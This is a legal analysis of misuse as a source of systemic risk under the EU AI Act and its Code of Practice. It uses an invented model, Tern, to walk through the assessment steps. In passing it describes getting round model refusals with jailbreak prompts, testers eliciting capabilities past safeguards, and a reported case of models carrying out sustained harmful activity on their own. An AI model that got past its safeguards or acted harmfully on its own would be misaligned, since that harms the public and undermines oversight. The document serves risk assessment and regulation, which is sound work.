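# Intentional misuse as a source of systemic risk under the EU AI Act

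## What is systemic risk under the AI Act, and where does misuse come in?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that screens job applicants, and a company's duties depend largely on what its product is for. Chapter V instead covers the models on which companies build such products. A model's provider is whoever develops it and places it on the market under its own name. Providers of the most capable models must also find and reduce "systemic risks", which include risks that arise when somebody deliberately uses a model to do harm.

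The word "misuse" appears in a recital of the Act, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, but not in the definition of systemic risk or the article that sets out the duties. It also appears in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document from July 2025 that describes one way to meet those duties. To understand its duties on misuse, a provider has to read all of these together.

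### Which models the rules cover

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many kinds of downstream product. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all fit. Since generality is hard to measure, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gave a rule of thumb in its July 2025 guidelines. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

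Only some of these models legally count as having systemic risk, and Article 51 sets out two ways a model can qualify. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has them if its training used a total of more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure in the guidelines. Under Recital 111, this total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and computation is only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". A provider may contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

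The second route is for the Commission to designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It weighs criteria listed in an annex to the Act, including the model's training data, number of users, autonomy and access to tools. The Commission noted in guidance on AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. A model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations can therefore still fall under the rules.

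Neither route depends on whether anyone has misused the model or is likely to. The provider considers this at the next step, when it has to assess the risks.

### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 adds four duties to those that every provider of a general-purpose model has:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to see how it fails;
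- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, "including their sources", that may stem from the development, the marketing or the use of the model;
- to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The second duty matters most for misuse. It refers to "use" without qualification, so it covers use by criminals as well as by paying customers. It also requires the provider to consider the "sources" of a risk, meaning whatever might cause it, and the Code's list of sources includes malicious actors. Article 55 does not use the Act's defined term "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The term would fit badly there because Article 3(13) limits it to AI systems used in ways that depart from their intended purpose, and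 a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose.

Recital 114 adds that providers should evaluate a model, in particular before its first release, and continue their assessment throughout its life. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

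### The definition, clause by clause

Article 3(65) bases its definition of systemic risk on the Act's definition of "risk", which is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. An assessment therefore has to consider both. A remote chance of an epidemic and the near-certainty of many small thefts are both risks in this sense.

The risk must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which excludes many misuse risks. If a would-be poisoner can get the same help from a textbook or a model several years old, the danger is real but hard to call specific to the most advanced capabilities. How strictly to read "specific" is less clear. The Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or through scaffolding, the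 software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.

The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either through the models' reach or through "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. Because reasonably foreseeable harm counts, a provider cannot wait until harm occurs to act. Read literally, the definition covers even a public health disaster only through its effect on the market. This odd wording probably reflects the Act's legal basis as an internal market measure. The definition sets no numerical threshold for "significant".

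Finally, the effects must be ones "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from the model's provider, through the companies that build on the model, to the people who use their products. For example, if a model's safeguards are weak, a trick that gets it to produce dangerous instructions may also work in many of the products built on it.

Systemic risk has a different meaning under the AI Act than in banking. The legal scholar Samuel Carey (2025) points out in *Regulating Uncertainty* that systemic risk in finance means a cascade inside a connected system, where one failing bank brings down others. Under the AI Act, the risk can also come from outside, through a model's interaction with the society around it. A person who deliberately misuses a model is a clear example of an outside cause.

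### Why a single fraud does not qualify

Suppose a man uses a chatbot to write messages in which he poses as a pensioner's grandson, and the pensioner sends him €6,000. This is intentional misuse and the loss is serious, but it is not a systemic risk. The risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because a much weaker model or any fluent writer could have produced the messages. One household's loss also has no significant impact on the Union market, and it does not spread along the value chain.

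The same offence could damage people's trust in phone calls and bank transfers across several countries if a model held ten thousand such conversations at once, unsupervised, in every EU language and with cloned voices. If this were possible only with the most advanced models, a provider would have to consider it. The pensioner's case would then be some evidence of who attempts this kind of offence and whether it works.

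### What recital 110 contains

The first sentence of Recital 110 gives an open-ended list of harms: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, damage to democratic processes and to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

The second sentence lists what makes such risks larger or smaller. They grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and they "are influenced by conditions of misuse", as well as by the model's reliability, security and autonomy, the way its provider releases it and "the potential to remove guardrails". The legislators did not define "conditions of misuse". The phrase most naturally refers to the circumstances in which people misuse a model: who has access to it, how many of them want to do harm, and how much harm they are able to do. On that reading, misuse is a factor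 that raises or lowers a systemic risk, and the Code treats malicious actors the same way.

The recital's third sentence covers risks that "international approaches have so far identified" as needing attention. It begins with two causes, "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". Intentional misuse means that a person wants to cause harm and the model helps. Issues of control arise when a model acts in ways that the people responsible for it did not intend. The recital then lists particular dangers without sorting them by cause. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of the wording, not part of the law.

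| Danger in recital 110 | What the recital mentions | Does it need a misuser? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | Lower barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons | Almost always |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, operational use | Usually |
| Interaction and tool use | Control of physical systems, interference with critical infrastructure | Not necessarily |
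| Self-replication | Models that copy themselves or train other models | No |
| Bias and discrimination | Risks to individuals, communities or societies | No |
| Disinformation and harm to privacy | Threats to democratic values and human rights | Often |
| Chain reactions | One event affecting up to an entire city, field of activity or community | Not necessarily |

Misuse can therefore play a part in several of the listed risks, so a provider cannot treat it as a separate entry. The Code's drafters narrowed the list to four risks that every signatory must assess. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Deliberate misuse is the obvious concern in all of them except loss of control.

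### Articles, recitals and the Code

The Commission can investigate and fine a provider that breaches Article 55, which is binding, but it could not penalise anyone for breaching recital 110, because a recital has no binding force of its own. Under the settled case law of the EU's Court of Justice, judges may use a recital to interpret an unclear article but not to depart from a clear one. The Commission could still argue that a risk assessment that ignored deliberate misuse falls short of Article 55, because recital 110 shows what the legislators intended. The Commission's guidelines rank below recitals. According to its *General FAQ*, they do not bind anyone, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

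The Code is voluntary. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a formal European technical standard written at the Commission's request) is published. Providers who do not adhere to the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. CSET wrote in July 2025 that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would presume a provider who follows it complies with the law. The legislators have since ruled that out in recital 41 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), where they stated that codes of practice "have limited legal effect" and grant no such presumption. Following the Code is good evidence of compliance, but the Commission can still find that evidence insufficient.

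The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*), and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not listed either. The length of the list is a little misleading, since the safety chapter matters only to the few companies whose models are classified as having systemic risk.

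Signing the code of practice mostly changes how a company shows that it complies. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi added that they could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) noted that companies that decline do not get that certainty. The duties in Article 55 are the same for both groups. Meta, which declined, has to assess the sources of systemic risk just as OpenAI, a signatory, does, but it may choose its own method and must then persuade the Commission that the method is adequate.

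The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, changed almost none of this. Its best-known change postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are rules about products, to December 2027 and August 2028. Articles 51 to 55 and the definitions of a general-purpose model, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk are unchanged. The Commission lost its power to approve a code through an implementing act, a form of binding secondary legislation, and now publishes an assessment of the code's adequacy instead. The Omnibus also added a ban, from 2 December 2026, on certain AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban deals with misuse directly and applies without proof of systemic risk.

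### Is the category too uncertain to use?

Carey mainly argues that the legislators did not know what harm these models would do, and that the law reflects their ignorance. "High-impact" means as capable as the best models so far, a standard that changes as new models are released. The computation threshold is also backward-looking, because it derives from existing models. Borrowing a phrase from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Carey calls the result an empty formula, which looks like a decision but leaves the real one for later. One parallel Carey draws is with an EU rule on fishing nets. Legislators designed it to let small fish escape, and scientists later questioned whether it was wise to catch the large ones.

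Carey is right that the definition of high-impact capabilities is relative and that the Act doesn't fix how much harm is "significant". The criticism of the threshold is weaker. Carey writes that it wrongly assumes models below 10^25 operations to be free of systemic risk, but Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission designate such models, a power Carey's own article describes. Carey also objects that the thresholds don't show which risks the law is meant to prevent, but Article 51 is for classifying models. Article 3(65) and recital 110 set out the risks, which include weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation.

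Carey also finds a gap between the rules for models and the rules for systems. A company can build a product on a model with systemic risk and have few duties beyond transparency, unless the product itself counts as high-risk. The Act closes some of this gap. Under recital 114, the model provider's duties apply whether it supplies the model alone or embedded in a product, and recital 97 confirms that they continue when the provider builds its model into its own system. The gap remains where one company builds on another's model. If a fraudster uses a small firm's app, that firm has no duty to assess systemic risk. The model's provider does, but it may know much less about the app's users.

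The strongest objection for misuse is about delegation. Carey argues that the Act leaves the content of systemic risk to a code that the regulated companies helped to shape, and that they will favour risks they can measure. Carey was working from the Code's third draft. In the final version, signatories cannot drop CBRN or cyber risks, and they must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But CSET's account of that version confirms much of the worry, because providers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, as long as they set measurable criteria in advance. Two companies could agree on how many people are likely to try to misuse a model, and how skilled those people are, but reach opposite conclusions about releasing it, and nothing in Article 3(65) or recital 110 would show which company was wrong.

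## Why does the Code count malicious actors as a source of risk?

Article 55 of the Act requires providers to assess the sources of systemic risks, and Article 56 requires the Code to identify those sources where appropriate. People who want to do harm are an obvious source, since many of the dangers in recital 110 need someone to bring them about. The Code includes them as part of one entry in a long list. Some critics think the Code still gives deliberate misuse too much weight, while others think the Act gives it too little.

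### Where misusers appear in Appendix 1.3

The Code's glossary defines a systemic risk source as a factor that "alone or in combination with other factors might give rise to systemic risk". Appendix 1.3 of the safety chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) gives a non-exhaustive list of 37 such factors in three groups.

- **Capabilities** are what a model can do. The 14 entries include offensive cyber capabilities, CBRN capabilities, manipulation and long-horizon planning.
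- **Propensities** are what a model tends to do. The ten entries include discriminatory bias, "hallucination" and "lawlessness", meaning a tendency to act without reasonable regard for the law.
- **Affordances and other sources** are what a model's setup and surroundings make possible. The 13 entries include its access to tools, the way its provider releases it and the people who might use it.

For example, writing working malware is a capability, and a tendency to write insecure code is a propensity. A ransomware gang's access to the model belongs in the last group.

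Point 9 of that group is "offence-defence balance, including the potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors". The Code therefore treats these actors as part of a model's circumstances. A provider can't find out how many there are by testing the model, and the risk can rise while the model stays the same, for instance if a more skilled group of criminals takes an interest in it.

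Point 9 is oddly worded, because the offence-defence balance usually means whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more, not how many attackers there are. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, is useful both to a thief and to the engineer who repairs those flaws. A tool that favours defenders can still do a lot of damage if there are enough attackers. The glossary does not define the phrase, which is best read as an instruction to consider both who might attack with the model's help and how well others could use the same model to defend themselves.

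The Code is much more precise about people who might steal a model than about people who might misuse one. Its glossary describes a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, but gives no such benchmark for the number, capacity or motivation of misusers.

### Sources that act together with misusers

Misusers need a capable model to create a systemic risk, and several other entries in the list affect how much the model helps them. For example, a provider might train a model to refuse to plan an intrusion into a hospital's network, even though the model is capable of doing so.

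Point 5 is the model's "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", which affects how much skill a malicious actor needs. Far fewer people can get past a model's refusals if doing so takes experts several weeks than if a teenager can do it with a prompt copied from a forum.

Points 6 and 7 concern theft and weak infrastructure security. Thieves who copy the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, can run it out of the provider's sight and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Few groups could carry out such a theft, but if one did and posted the weights online, others could misuse the model too.

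The provider's release strategy, at point 3, can make theft unnecessary, because anyone can download and alter a model's weights if the provider publishes them. A provider that instead runs the model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. The second and third drafts of the Code acknowledged that providers have different tools for reducing risk once weights are freely available.

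Point 8 is the number of users, including people who use products built on the model. If one user in a million (an invented proportion) wanted to attack a hospital, a model with 300 million users would have 300 such users, not counting anyone who would sign up specifically to attack one. Point 2, scalability, makes counting users even less informative, because one person may be able to run many copies of a model at once.

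Finally, point 10 is the vulnerability of whatever the model might affect. A malicious actor using the same model will do more damage to a hospital that hasn't updated its software for years than to one with a good security team.

Some of the sources of risk in Appendix 1.3 overlap, and the appendix has no rule for combining them. For example, weak guardrails increase the number of people who can misuse a model, so a provider that scored "weak guardrails" and "many capable misusers" separately and added the scores would count the effect of weak guardrails twice.

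### What "asymmetric impact" means

Appendix 1.2 lists three essential characteristics of systemic risk, which restate the definition in Article 3(65), and six contributing characteristics, such as high velocity and difficulty of reversal. The last contributing characteristic is asymmetric impact, which means a few actors or events can trigger the risk and cause harm out of proportion to their number.

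This characteristic is only a contributing one, so a risk can be systemic without it. It is also not enough to make a risk systemic by itself. For example, a lone arsonist can cause disproportionate harm, but that harm has nothing to do with advanced AI.

A small number of misusers does not always mean a small risk. If five people release a pathogen that spreads from person to person, a sixth would hardly change the death toll. Losses from fraud probably grow more steadily with the number of fraudsters. A provider should therefore give more weight to the number of misusers when it assesses fraud, and more to the capacity of the most skilled ones when it assesses pathogens. The characteristic also covers "events", so an accident such as a single faulty software update could have an asymmetric impact too.

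### How the wording changed

The same experts wrote three drafts, which the Commission published for comment before the final version.

| Version | Phrase about misusers | Other treatment of intent |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), November | "number, capacity, and willingness of bad actors" | Actor and intent are two of the dimensions for describing a risk |
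| European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, December 2024 | Adds "potential" before "number" | Both dimensions are gone; the discrimination risk excludes intentional misuse |
| European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), March | "potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" | Discrimination is no longer a compulsory risk |
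| Final Code, July 2025 | Unchanged | No general statement about separating intentional from unintentional risks |

The first draft had the most explicit scheme for classifying risks by actor and intent. The actor behind a risk could be a state, a group, an individual, an autonomous AI agent or nobody identifiable. The risk could be caused intentionally or unintentionally, and unintentional causes included misalignment, in which a model acts against what people want. A provider using this scheme would have had to consider, for each risk, who might cause it and whether they would mean to. The drafters did not explain why they removed it.

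The smaller changes are harder to interpret. Adding "potential" suggests that providers should consider people who might misuse a model once it is available, as well as those already known to do so. "Motivation" is a little broader than "willingness" because it includes the reasons someone wants to do harm. These reasons can matter; for example, a thief who wants money may give up when the scheme is no longer profitable. But the drafters' note on the third draft mentions only refinements and clarifications, so the drafters may simply have preferred the word.

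The second draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but only where it came from a model's own propensities. This would not have covered an employer who deliberately used a model to reject applicants from one ethnic group. The drafters then removed discrimination from the compulsory list. In the third draft, they explained that some of the risks they had considered were serious, but other parts of the AI Act or other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, dealt with them better.

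All three drafts of the Code began with drafting principles, including that measures "might need to differentiate between intentional and unintentional risks". The final Code has no such principles, and its recitals don't mention the distinction. Parts of the idea remain in its descriptions of CBRN risk and cyber offence, which both refer to lower barriers for "malicious actors", and in its requirement that evaluators be at least as good at drawing out a model's capabilities as the misusers in the relevant scenario.

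The drafters also cut two references to deliberate harm between the third draft and the final text. The third draft included "large-scale fraud" under harmful manipulation, and it listed "intentional modifications, or attempts to bypass safeguards" as possible causes of loss of control. A provider could still take such cases into account, although the final descriptions of those two risks contain neither phrase.

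### Did the drafters overstate deliberate misuse?

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a response to the Code's first draft, argued that the drafters had their priorities wrong. Hugging Face, whose platform hosts openly shared models, said that three of the six risk categories relied mainly on an assumption of malicious users. It named CBRN risks and large-scale persuasion among them, and the third is presumably cyber offence. It saw the main danger as unintentional harm from careless or premature commercial deployment as models became part of everyday infrastructure. Its examples included a failure in AI-generated code that causes a worldwide outage, like the one that followed a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024, and a model that summarises people's histories for decisions about their unemployment benefits.

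Hugging Face also objected to how the drafters had arrived at their categories, because the list resembled the safety policies of a few large developers, who had chosen and defined the risks without much outside scrutiny. Small developers rely on shared research, so they would struggle to comply where there was no scientific consensus. Hugging Face has an interest here because it depends on open models and small developers, but that doesn't make its argument wrong. The three categories it proposed instead still included misuse, in the form of "drastically scaling up" abuse, for example by hackers who use a model to search terabytes of data for leaked passwords.

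The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) made a similar complaint from a human rights perspective. It thought the list favoured severe risks of unclear likelihood over harms to fundamental rights that were already supported by evidence. The third draft moved away from what CDT wanted, and civil society groups protested in a joint letter published by CDT (2025) that the drafters now included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis".

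The drafters' best reply comes from the definition of systemic risk. The chairs wrote the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. In their statement on the final text, published with the chapter, they wrote that the core of the definition is that a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Many careless deployments do not meet that requirement. A benefits office, for example, can wrongly reject claims using a model that is several years old. Hugging Face could answer that offices hand over such decisions only because the newest models seem good enough. But then the harm comes from a model that is less capable than its sellers promised, and the Act's rules on high-risk systems fit that problem better. Those rules have been postponed, which leaves a gap in the meantime.

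The other criteria only partly justify the choice of risks. In the second draft, the drafters said they had also looked for risks that major international reports recognised, that providers could assess and for which there was "established practice". The last criterion is somewhat circular, because the established practice was largely that of the big developers, so a risk they had never measured was less likely to make the list. The drafters removed these practical criteria from the third draft because the criteria might change or depend on a signatory's circumstances, but all four remaining risks had been on the earlier lists.

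The final Code covers careless use to some extent. Appendix 1.3 lists "lack of performance reliability" among the propensities and, as point 13 of its last group, "inappropriate use of the model", such as using it for tasks that don't match its capabilities. Signatories must also consider whether major accidents or risks to critical sectors could be systemic. They may conclude that these are not systemic for their model, but they must assess the four specified risks whatever they find.

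Later evidence has strengthened the case for listing cyber offence in particular. In its comments on the third draft, Hugging Face still objected to the list but called cyber offence "by far the most concrete" of the four risks. In a July 2026 working draft, the security engineer Eric Rescorla, writing as ekr (2026), concluded that AI was very effective at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and that attackers had the advantage and might keep it for some time. He also warned that AI agents can behave unpredictably even when nobody is attacking them, which supports Hugging Face's wider point.

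Hugging Face's criticism has held up better for manipulation. The company argued that persuasion depends too much on context to be evaluated properly by testing a model alone. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Commission's taskforce of signatories was still discussing how to identify manipulation scenarios at its third meeting, held after the Code was finished. Hugging Face called the CBRN risk "remote" based on research available in 2024, and providers have to recheck that judgement with each new generation of models.

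### Does the Act cover too little misuse?

The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, has almost the opposite complaint. Its *Risk without borders* divides malicious use into nine risks and checks how well the AI Act covers each.

| Coverage by the Act, according to Elcano | Risks |
|---|---|
| No direct coverage | Biological and chemical weapons; autonomous systems that somebody deliberately sets loose to do harm; autonomous weapons; concentration of power |
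| Partial or indirect | Disinformation; fake and abusive content; fraud and scams; cyber offence |
| Relatively extensive | State surveillance and oppression |

Elcano accepts that the gaps are partly intentional. Fraud, cyberattacks and the use of biological weapons were crimes long before modern AI, and legislators wanted to avoid regulating them twice. The Act also leaves out personal, non-professional use, because monitoring it would require mass surveillance. Elcano considers this sensible within the EU but a weakness in the Act as a model for other countries, since they are unlikely to adopt all the other EU laws it relies on. It adds that AI makes crime easier and more tempting, so the threat of prosecution may deter fewer people.

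Elcano's analysis is a useful overview of the Act, but it understates the Act's coverage of the most capable models. It does not discuss the Code, which requires signatories to assess both CBRN and cyber offence risks. It dismisses the Act's rules on systemic risk as "generic" for bioweapons, although a generic duty to assess and reduce systemic risks can still be demanding. It also treats the duties of these models' providers as based on "reasonably foreseeable misuse", a term that does not appear in Article 55. The Digital Omnibus, which Elcano criticised at the proposal stage for narrowing the Act, has since partly filled one gap by banning certain systems that generate abusive images.

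One of the gaps Elcano identifies does carry over into the Code. Someone who deliberately releases a destructive autonomous system is misusing it, but the resulting danger is that nobody can stop the system. The third draft's reference to "intentional modifications" would have brought this kind of case under loss of control. Elcano's criticism also applies more strongly to companies that haven't signed the Code, such as Meta, because Article 55 itself doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or malicious actors.

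## What steps must a provider take to assess misuse?

A signatory starts its assessment with the list of risk sources in Appendix 1.3. Samwald and colleagues set out the remaining steps in Commitments 2 to 4 of the safety chapter. The signatory identifies the systemic risks of its model, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. It must do this before placing the model on the market, and again later if its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold.

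Suppose a company is about to release Tern, a model with systemic risk. Tern and all the figures given for it are invented. The company will run Tern on its own servers and expects 40 million users. Tern writes software well, so the company worries about ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand money to unlock them.

The company first writes a Framework, a document describing its process and its criteria for accepting a risk. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, has published a free template with the same steps in the same order, but warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code.

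### Identifying risks and writing scenarios

Under Measure 2.1, the company has to include the four specified risks. It also compiles its own list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using past incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office. It then analyses the nature and sources of these risks and keeps the ones that are systemic. This is the first step that requires it to consider misusers. For example, it might keep large-scale investment fraud on the list after finding that organised groups already commit it with weaker models and would have an obvious reason to switch to Tern.

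As worded, the duty to analyse sources applies to the provider's own list of risks, and the four specified risks are identified separately. A provider could therefore argue that it needn't consider malicious actors when it identifies cyber offence as a risk. This would save it little work, since it can't carry out the later steps without deciding who the attackers are.

Measure 2.2 requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, meaning descriptions of how the risk might materialise, and leaves their number and detail to the provider. It doesn't say that a scenario must describe the misuser, but Appendix 3.2 implies this by referring to "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, likewise recommends in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that developers state what tools, skills and resources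 an attack requires and how capable the different attackers are, from novices to "advanced persistent threat" groups, which are often teams backed by a state.

A scenario therefore needs more detail than "criminals use Tern to attack hospitals." It could describe five people who have bought stolen passwords before, but have never written their own attack software, and who use Tern to break into regional hospitals, copy patient records and lock the systems. They want money and would stop if the ransoms no longer covered their costs. In another scenario, a state-backed team wants to disrupt hospitals during a crisis and doesn't care about the cost. The company needs both scenarios, because a safeguard that makes attacks slower and more expensive might stop the first group but not the second.

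### Gathering information about the world

Measure 3.1 requires "model-independent information", which means research and data that aren't tied to a specific model. The suggested methods include literature reviews, incident databases, expert interviews, forecasts and analyses of what other models on the market can do. Before release, a provider has to get nearly all its information about the number and motivation of misusers from this step. Tern's company might count active ransomware groups in police reports, interview hospital security staff and check whether rival models already offer the same help.

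It can also learn from other providers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes people and groups that misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026, and assesses how much the models helped them from the speed, scale and depth of their attacks. Anthropic thinks commentators focus too much on AI that writes exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), because attackers gain more from using AI throughout an attack. If so, Tern's company should test how much its model helps with whole intrusions, as well as with finding flaws. But such a report covers only the misusers a provider has caught, so it is better evidence of what misusers do than of how many there are.

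Under Measure 3.5, the provider must keep gathering information after release. Suggested methods include watching public forums and known malware for patterns of use, and recording breaches of the model's use restrictions.

### Testing the model as a misuser would

Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations, which can range from question sets to studies of how much a model helps people with a task. They must include some open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the technical work of bringing out everything a model can do. Appendix 3.2 therefore requires testers to "at least" match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in the relevant scenario.

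Suppose Tern's testers set it 20 practice intrusions, and it completes nine when given one plain prompt for each. The five criminals wouldn't stop after one attempt. They could download free software that lets Tern run commands, read the error messages and try again, and they could get round its refusals with a prompt copied from a forum. When the testers use both methods, Tern completes 16. A company that reported only the first result would understate the risk from these criminals.

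The rule sets a minimum. Appendix 3.2 separately requires both state-of-the-art elicitation and testing with the tools that customers are likely to connect to the model, so a provider can't justify weak tests by writing scenarios about unskilled misusers. The comparison with misusers probably matters most when the misusers are highly capable, such as a state-backed team with its own AI engineers and a large computing budget. If a provider publishes its model's weights, testers should also try retraining the model, as misusers could.

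No provider can be sure that it has met this standard. Appendix 3.4 treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but misusers can keep trying for as long as the model is available, and they can share what they find. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that others may put much more effort into eliciting capabilities than the company puts into assessing risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use and misuse. Tern's 16 successes are also best read as a lower bound.

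The testers also need access to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations. Otherwise they may record a refusal as a lack of ability, when someone determined to misuse the model would get round the refusal. They test the safeguards separately, including under attack.

### Bringing in outsiders

Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators, in addition to the provider's own staff, to test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the provider. The provider may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. A provider doesn't need external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one, or if it can't find anyone qualified despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the provider must take the extra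 uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Outside evaluators can be especially useful for assessing misuse, because a government institute may know things about attackers that a company doesn't. They may also find risks other than misuse. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 without its normal safeguards and with internet access. The institute reported "sustained, potentially harmful activity" by the models themselves, which concerns loss of control at least as much as misuse.

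### Modelling and estimating the risk

Under Measure 3.3, risk modelling means working out the pathways by which a scenario could lead to harm. The criminals in the first Tern scenario have to get into a hospital's network, spread through it, lock the files, collect a ransom and launder the money. For each step, the company considers whether the criminals could manage it without Tern, how much Tern helps and what would make them give up. If Tern makes break-ins much easier but doesn't help with laundering, the shortage of people who can launder money may limit how many groups succeed, which tests of the model alone wouldn't show.

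Measure 3.4 then requires the provider to estimate the probability and severity of harm. The provider can express the estimate as a score such as "moderate", a matrix or a probability distribution. Tern's company might estimate a 5 to 10% chance per year of attacks that cause between €100 million and €1 billion of damage. This estimate depends on how many groups attempt an attack, but the Code gives no formula for including that number. The Code also allows a purely qualitative score, so "moderate" could rest on almost any assumption about misusers.

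### Comparing the risk with the tiers

Measure 4.1 requires the provider to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. For the specified risks, it must use risk tiers that are measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities". At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For other risks, the provider can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

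Suppose Tern enters the second cyber tier if it can complete at least 15 of the 20 practice intrusions. It completed 16, so it is in that tier, although it would have looked safe based on its nine successes in the simpler test. The Framework must describe in advance, at a high level, the safeguards each tier requires.

The company must also apply a safety margin to allow for uncertainty about the sources of risk, weaknesses in the assessment and safeguards that fail. A safeguard can fail simply because it is not running, and a provider that assumes its filters are always on would miss this possibility. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in protection that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. In Tern's case, a margin of two tasks would have put the model in the second tier at 13 successes.

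Under Measure 4.2, the company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the identification, analysis and decision. Tern's company could offer the strongest cyber functions only to customers it has vetted. Anthropic did something similar when it released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is available for general use, while direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions in biology and cybersecurity, is limited to vetted people and organisations. Such a restriction means fewer people could misuse the model, but it doesn't change what the underlying model can do.

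### Do capability tiers leave misusers out?

If the number of ransomware groups doubled a month before Tern's release, the risk would grow, but Tern would stay in the same tier because it would be no more capable than before. If the assessment depended only on tiers, the company could ignore the added risk.

Defining tiers by capabilities makes sense because a provider can measure capabilities before release, but can only guess how many criminals there will be next year. If the tier depended on that guess, a provider in a hurry could assume very few, and the AI Office would struggle to prove it wrong.

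The facts about misusers can still affect the decision in several ways:

- **Scenarios** describe who the misusers are, which affects how hard the testers have to try.
- **Modelling and estimates** must take into account the information the provider has already gathered. So must the final decision, which means that a provider can't learn that the number of groups has doubled and then disregard it.
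- **The safety margin** must cover changes and uncertainties in the sources of risk. The Code's example is a later improvement in capabilities, but Appendix 1.3 lists malicious actors as a source too.
- **The tiers** may "additionally incorporate" risk estimates, so a provider could define a tier partly by the harm it expects.

The most sensible reading is that the tier shows which safeguards the provider has to consider, and the facts about misusers help to show whether those safeguards are enough. But the Code doesn't say how much weight to give these facts, so a provider could mention them in one paragraph and say it had taken them into account. This reading also doesn't help much when a very large number of people want to misuse a model just below a tier, unless the provider looks beyond the tier.

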